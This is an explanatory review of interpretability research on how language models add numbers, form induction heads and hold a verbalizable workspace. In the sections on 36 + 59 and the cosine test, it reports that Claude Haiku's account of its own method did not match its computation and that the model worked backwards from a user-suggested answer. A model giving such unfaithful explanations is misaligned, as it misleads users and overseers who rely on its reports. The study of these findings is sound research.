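If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1 to the input of t. This input is the sum of the contributions from all the incoming arrows, and t becomes active only if it is high enough. The sum is this simple because the researchers keep the attention patterns from the original model's run fixed.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. Those nodes explain about 20% less of the model's behaviour than the full set. They then group related features by hand, and the resulting set of connected features is their account of the circuit that produced the answer.

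### From 36 + 59 to 95

Addition suits this method unusually well because researchers can test a feature on every relevant problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, while a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of points.

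For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Lindsey and colleagues describe two parallel paths:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60. This in turn activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

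The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. An estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to select the right number, so the model doesn't need a separate step for carrying the 1. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a third path of intermediate precision, but the principle is the same.

The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums. A network of this kind needs such an intermediate step because a single feature that only totals one contribution from each number can't recognize every pair that adds up to 5 without also responding to wrong pairs. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activated it, then at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 would too, because those two problems contain the same four contributions in a different arrangement. The model can avoid this by first recognizing particular combinations and then connecting each one to its result. The features for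 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, for example, both promote answers ending in 5.

To check the graph, the researchers changed the activations in Haiku itself, setting each group of features to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had kept the estimate but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size path without disturbing the last digit.

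These results are good evidence for two separable paths, although not every detail fits neatly. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from 6 + 6, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits. When they suppressed the feature for the combination of 6 and 9, the model spread its probability over a range of about five numbers, which fits the idea that the remaining path supplies only an estimate.

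### Journal volumes and a made-up explanation

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so it was likely to end at minute 45. They also found it in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began around 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995. When they replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

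This reuse makes it unlikely that the model has memorized the answers to each kind of problem. It also makes the ability harder to trace to particular training text, because a list of references could train the same addition as a school worksheet.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. Given (4 + 5) * 3, it correctly answered 27. The features for 4 + 5 promoted 9 as an answer, but they also fed into later steps that multiplied the sum by 3. Other features, which detected that the expression had more steps, helped make 27 the output instead of 9.

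Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. They had also traced the answer 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the explanation did not match the computation they observed. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. If so, the training text accounts well for the model's description of its method but is misleading about the method it used.

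A model's written steps do not always match its computation, even when it writes them before the answer. In another test, the model had to calculate the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and suppressing the features involved made 0.8 less likely. In a different case, the written steps did match the computation. The model calculated the square root of 64, even when the user suggested a different final answer.

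### Heuristics or a helix

Two other studies examined arithmetic in open models and reached apparently opposite conclusions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules that each make some answers more likely. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that the models use a version of the Clock algorithm.

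Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama model, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to reproduce most of its arithmetic. Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns, such as whether the answer lay in a certain range. For 226 − 68, one neuron was active because the answer lay between 150 and 180. The small contributions of many neurons added up to the answer, 158, so no single neuron had to identify it.

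An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such pattern. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems that fit that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The remaining accuracy is consistent with several rules supporting each answer.

On problems the model got wrong, the matching neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer than on problems it got right. A shortage of rules doesn't explain the mistakes, because the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average. A person who forgets to carry makes a different kind of mistake, which leaves a specific wrong digit.

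Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, a number's activations approximately follow a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The line represents the size of the number. On the circle with T = 10, numbers with the same last digit fall in the same place, so 36 and 46 coincide. The circle with T = 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, GPT-J adds in four stages:

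1. It represents each number as a helix.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token of the problem.
3. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. Later layers turn this helix into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence for the first stage is strong. The researchers changed the first number in an addition problem, ran GPT-J on it, and then replaced the new number's activations with the original number's. This raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34. Using a fitted helix instead raised it by up to 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. A control helix, fitted to the numbers in a random order, had no such effect.

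The third stage is less certain. Rotating by one angle and then another requires multiplying their sines and cosines, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model does this. They say the Clock could be one of several methods working together, and their evidence for it was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The two studies disagree more about what to call the mechanism than about what the models contain. Both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their conclusions don't differ because of the choice of models. A neuron that takes its input mainly from the circle with T = 10 will respond to a last digit, and one that takes its input from the circle with T = 100 will respond to a range of sizes. In the first study's terms, each of these neurons would be a heuristic. Ameisen and colleagues likewise describe Haiku's addition as broadly consistent with both accounts,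 but they found important features that circles don't describe well, such as one for numbers beginning with 95.

Researchers still disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. It could rotate one angle by the other, which is a general rule, or look up memorized combinations, as the graph of Haiku suggests. Testing the model on new sums would not easily settle this, because a memorized table of all 100 one-digit sums would also give the right last digit for numbers of any length. Examining the model's components has ruled out some explanations, including a stored answer for every problem, but more than one still remains.

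*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) tries to connect the two accounts by following multi-digit addition through the layers of LLaMA-3-8B. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same ordinary addition for hours, days and months. To find the month four months after October, the model would first add 10 and 4 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. A network could instead do this in one step on a circle of 12, as the small Clock networks do with 59 numbers. The study isolated 28 neurons that help do the addition, but it doesn't claim that other models use the same mechanism.

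Haiku had been through post-training, but GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are base models, trained only to predict the next token. They answered about 80% and 77% of the two-digit sums correctly in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, so next-token training alone gave them a reusable method for addition. Like the method taught in school, theirs seems to use a table of one-digit sums, but otherwise it seems to work differently.

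### How far to trust the graph

An attribution graph describes the substitute model, which could reach the same outputs as the original in a different way. The graph may therefore not show which of the two addition procedures the original uses. On a varied set of prompts, the largest substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model only about half the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers add the missing parts back as error nodes, which makes the outputs match exactly but does not guarantee that the mechanisms match.

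Lindsey and colleagues mainly reply that they test the graph's predictions in the original model, as they did with 36 + 59. They also label and group the features before they see the results. Overall, a feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing it from the original model. But when they made the same change in the substitute and the original, the effects were similar one layer later and diverged considerably after that.

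The tests are also less strict than they might seem. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The way they made the changes also guaranteed some agreement with the graph. They therefore give most weight to effects on the model's answers, such as the change from 95 to 98, which are more convincing than the changes inside the network.

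The method takes attention patterns as given, so it can show what information moved between tokens but not why. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues consider this gap one of the most important problems to solve. When the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the researchers could not trace why, because nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes.

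Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample of what the model does. Even for addition, they mislabeled features when they looked only at ordinary text. They thought the feature for the combination of 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5, and corrected this only after plotting all 10,000 problems. There is no such complete test for a feature that seems to represent, say, a harmful request.

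Work in 2026 has extended these tools. *CLT-Forge* provides a software library for training cross-layer transcoders and building attribution graphs at scale, which should make it easier for other groups to check these results. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* adapts circuit tracing to explain how a model comes to represent a concept the researcher chooses, not just how it produces an output token. These advances don't by themselves ensure that a substitute model works the same way as the original.

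Nikankin and colleagues also studied how their heuristics develop during training, using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics formed gradually. At every stage they examined, disabling 25 of the relevant neurons in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method during that period. The saved copies show when the neurons took on their roles, but not which training documents were responsible.

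## Induction heads: tracing one component to the data that formed it

Researchers can apply data attribution to a component of a model, instead of to the model's answers, to find out which documents gave the component its role. The best-developed example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. For instance, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" a more likely prediction.

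### Two heads in successive layers

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head. Suppose a prompt contains a made-up code for colours, "red 7 blue 4 red", and the model has to predict what comes next. The previous-token head records at each position which token came just before it.

| Position | Token | Record added by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
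| 1 | red | none |
| 2 | 7 | red |
| 3 | blue | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | blue |
| 5 | red | 4 |

The induction head searches for a position whose record contains the current token, "red". It finds position 2 and raises the probability of 7. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because the 7 and the second "red" share no information until the first layer has connected the 7 to the "red" before it.

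The same rule works for any A and B, even random tokens that never appeared together in training, so the head isn't recalling common phrases. The rule also lets the model use the colour code correctly, even though no training document contains the code and the model's weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads might be responsible for most of it. They also suggested that some heads match similar tokens as well as identical ones, which would allow more than literal copying.

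### Early evidence from models and data

Olsson's team at Anthropic studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models never developed induction heads or much in-context learning.

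After this period, for example, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where the name had already appeared. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

When the researchers altered the design so that one layer was enough for an induction head, one-layer models developed in-context learning too. Disabling the induction heads in small models without feed-forward layers removed almost all in-context learning. For their largest models they had only the correlation, and they acknowledged that a more general change, such as learning to combine layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later disabled induction heads in larger models. On artificial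 sequences, the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference.

Also in 2022, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, investigated what kind of data produces in-context learning. They trained transformers on sequences of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight characters with their labels, then one more character for the network to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a network could memorize the labels or look for the same character earlier in the sequence. They measured the second ability using new characters with newly assigned labels.

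The networks learned from context only if characters in the training data came in bursts, with the same one appearing several times in a sequence, and if there were many different characters, each rare. Burstier data improved learning from context but weakened memory for the trained labels. A network could both learn from context and remember labels well when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the proportions found among words in natural languages. Recurrent networks, an older design, didn't learn from context on the same data, so the data alone were not enough.

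These experiments used images and measured the networks' answers, not their attention heads. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found that induction heads are more likely to form when pairs of tokens repeat often and the first token is usually followed by the second. Batch size and context length together predicted when the heads would form, regardless of model size. But these patterns of repetition are properties of the whole data set, so they don't identify which documents supply the repetition.

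### Aiming the influence formula at a head

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions to look for those documents. Ruis and colleagues had used them to estimate each document's effect on the likelihood of a response. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the effect on one head's behaviour, measured by how much its output directly raises the score of the correct next token in random sequences that repeat. They also limited the calculation to the head's own weights. The resulting score for each training sample estimates how much the sample would strengthen or weaken that head.

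Chen and colleagues retrained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and saved copies often enough to see the induction heads form. As a head forms, its induction score, the average attention it pays to the correct earlier position, rises from about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. For each model, they ranked all the training samples from the period around this rise, about 0.8 to 1.2 million samples and less than 1% of Pythia's full training.

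Sindlinger and colleagues found that influence functions work much better in some settings than in others, so a ranking like this needs an independent check. Chen and colleagues retrained the models so that they either did not learn from the highest-ranked samples or saw extra copies of them. The researchers usually used about 10% of the samples, but duplicated 12% for the largest model.

Leaving out the influential samples delayed or weakened the formation of induction heads in all four models, and duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had almost no effect. The results for previous-token heads were similar. For the largest model, the researchers left out only 10,000 of 716,800 samples, or 1.4%.

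### Repetitive text

Many of the most influential samples were highly repetitive. One was an XML file of colour settings that repeats a long string of characters for each colour with only a few changes. After the first string, an induction head can predict most of the next one. Others included computer code, database records and mathematical text in LaTeX, and one was just "Aczg" repeated. A developer cleaning a data set might well remove some of these samples.

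Repeated phrases alone don't account for the effect. Chen and colleagues also added samples that had not been chosen by influence but were otherwise similar, with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens. These helped less than the influential samples.

The researchers then tried to produce the useful structure artificially. They had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, describe the patterns in the 2,000 most influential samples for the smallest model and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. They added this text shortly before the heads formed or while they were forming.

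| Model | Synthetic samples added | Induction score without them | Induction score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The scores are from the end of the period studied. The gain was about 0.05 in every model, so the patterns found with the smallest model were useful at all four sizes. When the patterns came instead from the largest model's own influential samples, its score rose only to 0.521. In separate tests of three models, adding influential samples had no noticeable effect on general language modelling or recall of facts.

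### When the heads form, and whether they form

Chen and colleagues present their method as a way to trace the "causal origins" of a component, but their results mostly concern its timing. Without the influential samples, induction heads formed later, but they still formed. Models trained with and without those samples eventually reached similar induction scores, and the smallest model's score still rose noticeably when it learned from only 5% of the samples in the period.

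Individual samples were also largely interchangeable. In the smallest model, the most influential 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, and they were spread evenly over the period instead of appearing just before the heads formed. Chen and colleagues replaced the influential samples from one stretch of 100 steps with influential samples from earlier or later, and these worked better than random replacements. They conclude that the model learns gradually from repeated text until the head forms quickly, and that highly repetitive documents make this happen sooner. This explains the head more by a property that many documents share than by any particular set of documents.

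The effect of a text may also depend on what the model has already learned. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) trained a small transformer and measured how much repeated random sequences influenced one another. This influence rose just after scores began to rise for the heads that would become induction heads.

Heads can also change roles. In the smallest model, samples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, and heads kept their roles when the data changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became weaker while others became stronger and seemed to take over their role. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found a similar change in the heads that make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-1B, two heads were responsible for nearly all of this agreement early in training, but by step 18,000 a third had become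 the most important. The documents that helped form a head may therefore not explain which head performs that role in the finished model.

### Copying and other learning from the prompt

Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning in the retrained models by comparing the loss early and late in Wikipedia passages. The models benefited less from a long context when the influential samples were left out and more when they were duplicated, and the induction scores changed in the same directions. Together with the earlier experiments that disabled heads, these results support the view that repetitive text leads to induction heads, which help models use the prompt better. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that something else could still affect both the heads and the loss.

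However, this measure mostly reflects copying. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same text. For one, they left out the loss on the 31.7% of tokens that the model could have predicted by continuing an earlier pair. This removed much of the training pressure to form induction heads, and the model developed fewer and weaker ones. After 5,000 steps, it could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. Leaving out the loss on the same number of random tokens had almost no effect.

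They then tested both models on 34 tasks in which the prompt gives examples and the model has to supply an answer that isn't in the prompt. For instance, the answer to "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" is "Cairo".

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary model | Model with less training in copying |
|---|---|---|
| May include the right answer | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Never include the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

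The model trained less on copying did about as well as the ordinary model when the answer might appear among the examples, and better when it couldn't. But the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which rose suddenly in the ordinary model, got worse in this one. The two models did not differ significantly on this measure for tokens that copying couldn't predict.

Both models were weak at these tasks, and the second still had some induction heads, so the result doesn't rule out a role for induction heads. But it means that the claim that training data forms induction heads, which then produce an ability, is well supported only for copying and closely related uses of the prompt. Learning what a set of examples has in common is closer to reasoning, and it can develop without strong induction heads suddenly appearing.

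### Larger models and reasoning circuits

Chen and colleagues also ranked training samples for induction heads in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The top samples included alphabetical word lists, numbered television episodes and tables of monthly figures, which repeat a format more than exact words. These examples suggest that larger models may learn a more abstract form of repetition. But the researchers did not retrain either model, so there is no direct evidence that these samples affect the heads.

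Even a well-understood induction head only finds one match and copies what followed it. This is like following a single connection in the path-star task, rather than choosing the first step.

Nobody seems to have extended the method to a circuit for multi-step reasoning yet. The closest successor, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026), studies refusals. It fits a simple formula that uses 75 features to predict how strongly Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tends to refuse a request, then estimates how each of 200 fine-tuning examples would change the formula. This doesn't require knowing the circuit in advance. Retraining without the examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over training on the full set. But the formula is only a rough description of the model. On a balanced set of harmful requests, its predictions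 of whether the model would refuse were 63.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

To apply Chen and colleagues' method to reasoning, researchers would need a known component and a way to score how well that component works. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Pythia-6.9B would be a natural place to start, because many of them respond to simple, known patterns and Pythia's training data is public. Ranking the samples should be feasible, since it took 384 GPU-hours for the larger OLMo-2 model. Retraining a model of that size to check the ranking would take far more compute.

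## Neurons, brains and model components: what the analogy supports

Researchers who disable attention heads or trace features are borrowing from neuroscience, which has long tried to work out what each part of the brain does by recording cells and studying damage. Some people point out that brains reason although no single neuron does, and conclude that a system trained to predict tokens might reason too. Others argue that recording a network's components may not explain much, because neuroscientists have recorded huge numbers of neurons without finding out how people reason. Defenders of research on components answer that researchers have complete access to a network, which they don't have to a brain. Someone could accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

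### Parts that do not reason

A neuron combines the signals it receives and passes a signal on. Few people would call that reasoning, yet a brain full of such cells can plan a journey or check a proof. So it is a mistake to argue that a language model can't reason because it only adds and multiplies numbers. But the comparison gives no reason to think that a model does reason, because many things made of parts that don't reason, such as livers, don't reason either.

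In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), Scott Alexander makes a more developed argument, which is about how brains and models learn. Like Hussain and colleagues with their "next-child producers", he objects to treating a training objective as a description of the result. He adds that people are predictors too, and compares people and models at several levels:

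| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What set up the learning process | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | AI companies, which seek profit |
| How learning works | Largely by predicting what the senses will register next | Largely by predicting the next token |
| What learning produces | A model of the world, and methods such as carrying the one | Probably also a model of the world |
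| How cells or weights carry it out | Strange structures, such as doughnut-shaped patterns in the activity of cells that track location | Strange structures, such as helices |

On this account, a child learns addition partly because adding is the only way to correctly predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". The child later does sums without thinking about prediction, just as people solve equations without thinking about reproduction, even though evolution shaped their brains by selecting for it.

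For models, Alexander uses an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts line breaks. Suppose each line of a text has at most 40 characters, the current line has 34, and the next word has 8. With a space, the line would reach 43 characters, so the next token should be a line break. Tokens vary in length, so the model has to keep track of characters. According to Astral Codex Ten, Claude represents the count as a position on a helix in six dimensions, and rotates such curves to compare one number with another. Alexander tentatively suggests that it does this because a separate feature for every possible count would use too many features, while a single feature that grew with the count would need finer control than the model has.

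Predicting a line break is next-token prediction, since a line break is a token, and the model does it by counting and comparing. This is good evidence against the view that a predictor can only look up which token usually follows the last one, but it doesn't show that any particular model can reason about harder problems. The right-hand column of the table would look much the same for every network trained on next-token prediction, including the ones that failed, so the best way to tell such networks apart is to test them. For example, Othello-GPT passed Vafa and colleagues' tests for a coherent board after training on random games but failed them after training on championship games.

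Alexander also describes what happens above the level of helices, in both people and models, as "good, normal thinking", and gives carrying the one as an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of its own addition included carrying the one, but its components did something else.

The parallel between how people and models learn depends on predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. Alexander writes that neuroscientists increasingly see this as a key organizing principle of the brain. Most researchers accept that brains make predictions, but they disagree about whether prediction error drives most learning or is one of several mechanisms, along with innate structure and learning from reward. Evidence for prediction in vision or hearing also doesn't show that the same process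 produces deliberate reasoning.

Alexander's main point doesn't depend on predictive coding, because evolution is enough to show that a simple objective can produce something that thinks. But even if predictive coding is correct, a brain predicts sights, sounds and the effects of its own movements, so the brain's success would be weak evidence of what a system can learn from text alone.

### A microprocessor as a test case

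Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, and treated three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. When they removed transistors one at a time, some removals stopped only one of the games, even though transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two bits, that aren't specific to any game. The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although their work wasn't directly related to brightness. The methods found real patterns in the data without revealing how the chip processes information.

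The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If disabling a component removes an ability, the ability depends on that component, but the component may have a much more general function.

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Kording note that a programmer can use fewer than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognize objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They argue that such a network is far easier to understand through what produced it, chiefly its objective, architecture and learning rule, and they conjecture that the same is true of brains.

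This kind of explanation is short and helps show why a language model predicts text well, but it doesn't show how the model adds. Zhong and colleagues' networks all learned modular addition perfectly but used several different procedures. The explanation also doesn't distinguish between the two Othello-GPT networks, which differed only in their training games. An adequate explanation of this kind would therefore have to include the training data, which for a language model is trillions of tokens, so it would no longer be short.

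Naomi Saphra argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that researchers should study how a model develops during training as well as the finished model. She compares ignoring training with ignoring evolution in biology. A biologist who ignored evolution might look for the purpose of an organ that is a leftover from an ancestor, and a network may contain leftovers too. The heads that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-1B support her point, because the most important one changed during training and researchers can't see that change in the final weights. But training history mainly shows when a component took on a role. Researchers still have to examine the component to find out what the role is, as they do with induction heads.

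### The case against studying circuits

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that trying to explain models through their neurons and circuits will probably fail. The essay treats language models as complex systems, like the weather, whose overall behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. A leading model's weights also take up terabytes, and it seems unlikely that anyone could reduce them to a paragraph. A shorter description would leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

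This argument is persuasive when applied to an entire model at once, but researchers can explain one ability at a time. The account of how Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, takes only a few sentences. The worry about unusual cases is harder to answer, because few abilities are as easy to test completely as two-digit addition.

The essay also points to a poor record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model's decision. In 2020, researchers found that the maps barely changed when they replaced some of the model's layers with random values.
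- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern. The pattern vanished when they tried a different set of sentences.
- In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla. The components did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which describe activations using a small number of active features. A simple baseline had done better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

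These failures are good reasons to insist on controls, but they don't show that the project is impossible. The AI Frontiers essay calls the returns "roughly nonexistent" and doesn't discuss the work on addition that Anthropic had published two months earlier. Its preferred alternative is representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them. The essay's author has worked on this method, which also depends on recording and changing a model's activations. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which units to study and how much detail is useful, not about whether to look inside models.

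### Complete access and superposition

Researchers can record every activation in a network, change one value, and run the same input again with everything else unchanged. Neuroscientists can record only a small fraction of a person's neurons, and they can't return a brain to exactly the same state. But Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their simulated chip, and their analyses still didn't adequately explain how it processed information.

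Access to a system's internal parts is most useful when researchers have a specific explanation to test, as Lindsey and colleagues had for Haiku's addition. Removing parts and watching what fails, as in the study of the chip, is a much weaker test.

Researchers also need suitable units. In language models, single neurons are a poor choice because of superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, have to represent three features. They can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

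- sport: (1, 0)
- Canada: (−0.5, 0.87)
- music: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later part of the network checks for a feature by multiplying each neuron's activation by the corresponding number in that feature's direction and adding the results. A positive sum means the feature is active.

| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sport score | Canada score | Music score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
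| Canada | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Music | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Sport and Canada | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This works for any one or two features, but the three cancel out when all are active. So superposition is practical only if few features are active at a time, which is usually true of text because any one sentence covers few topics.

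We can learn little from neuron 1 alone. It has the value −0.5 for both Canada and music, so in a collection of text that never mentions music, it could look like a neuron for Canada. Something similar may have happened with the BERT neuron. Superposition is a good reason to study directions instead of neurons, but it doesn't show which directions matter.

### A workspace inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used global workspace theory, a theory of the brain, to decide which directions to look for. The theory holds that specialized processors do most of the brain's work separately and outside awareness, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity, from which many processors can read it. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude models have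 developed something with a similar function, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

In people, the usual sign that information is conscious is that they can report it, so the researchers looked for activations that a model is ready to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, uses a matrix for each layer ℓ:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

h(ℓ, t) stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t. The derivative measures how a small change in those activations would affect the final layer at position t′, which is either t or a later position. The researchers averaged this derivative over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a layer's activations by the averaged matrix and converting the result to token scores gives a ranked list of words. Because of the averaging, these are words the activations would tend to make the model say in general,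 not necessarily the ones it is about to say.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction. The J-space consists of the activations that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They tried similar swaps on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the new step 54% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70% of the time.

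The lens might have found only one of several equally important representations. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues identified the intermediate steps by another method and split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside explained about 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer to 28%, and to 6% when they also kept the J-space fixed. This is the best evidence that the J-space has a special role in this kind of reasoning.

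They also tested whether different calculations can use the same representation. After they swapped "France" for "China", for example, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and 101 succeeded when they doubled the strength of the change. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that the lens doesn't capture.

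### Tasks that bypass the workspace

Global workspace theory predicts that routine tasks can proceed without the workspace. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". Claude then answered that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

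The researchers found a similar result with line breaks. Claude started new lines at about the right width, although the lens showed no numbers, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties did not change where it broke the line. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. Alexander's example therefore shows that next-token prediction can produce elaborate machinery, but the task is automatic in this sense, more like keeping one's balance than working out a problem.

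The researchers then removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to produce. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model's ability to judge sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps stored its intermediate results.

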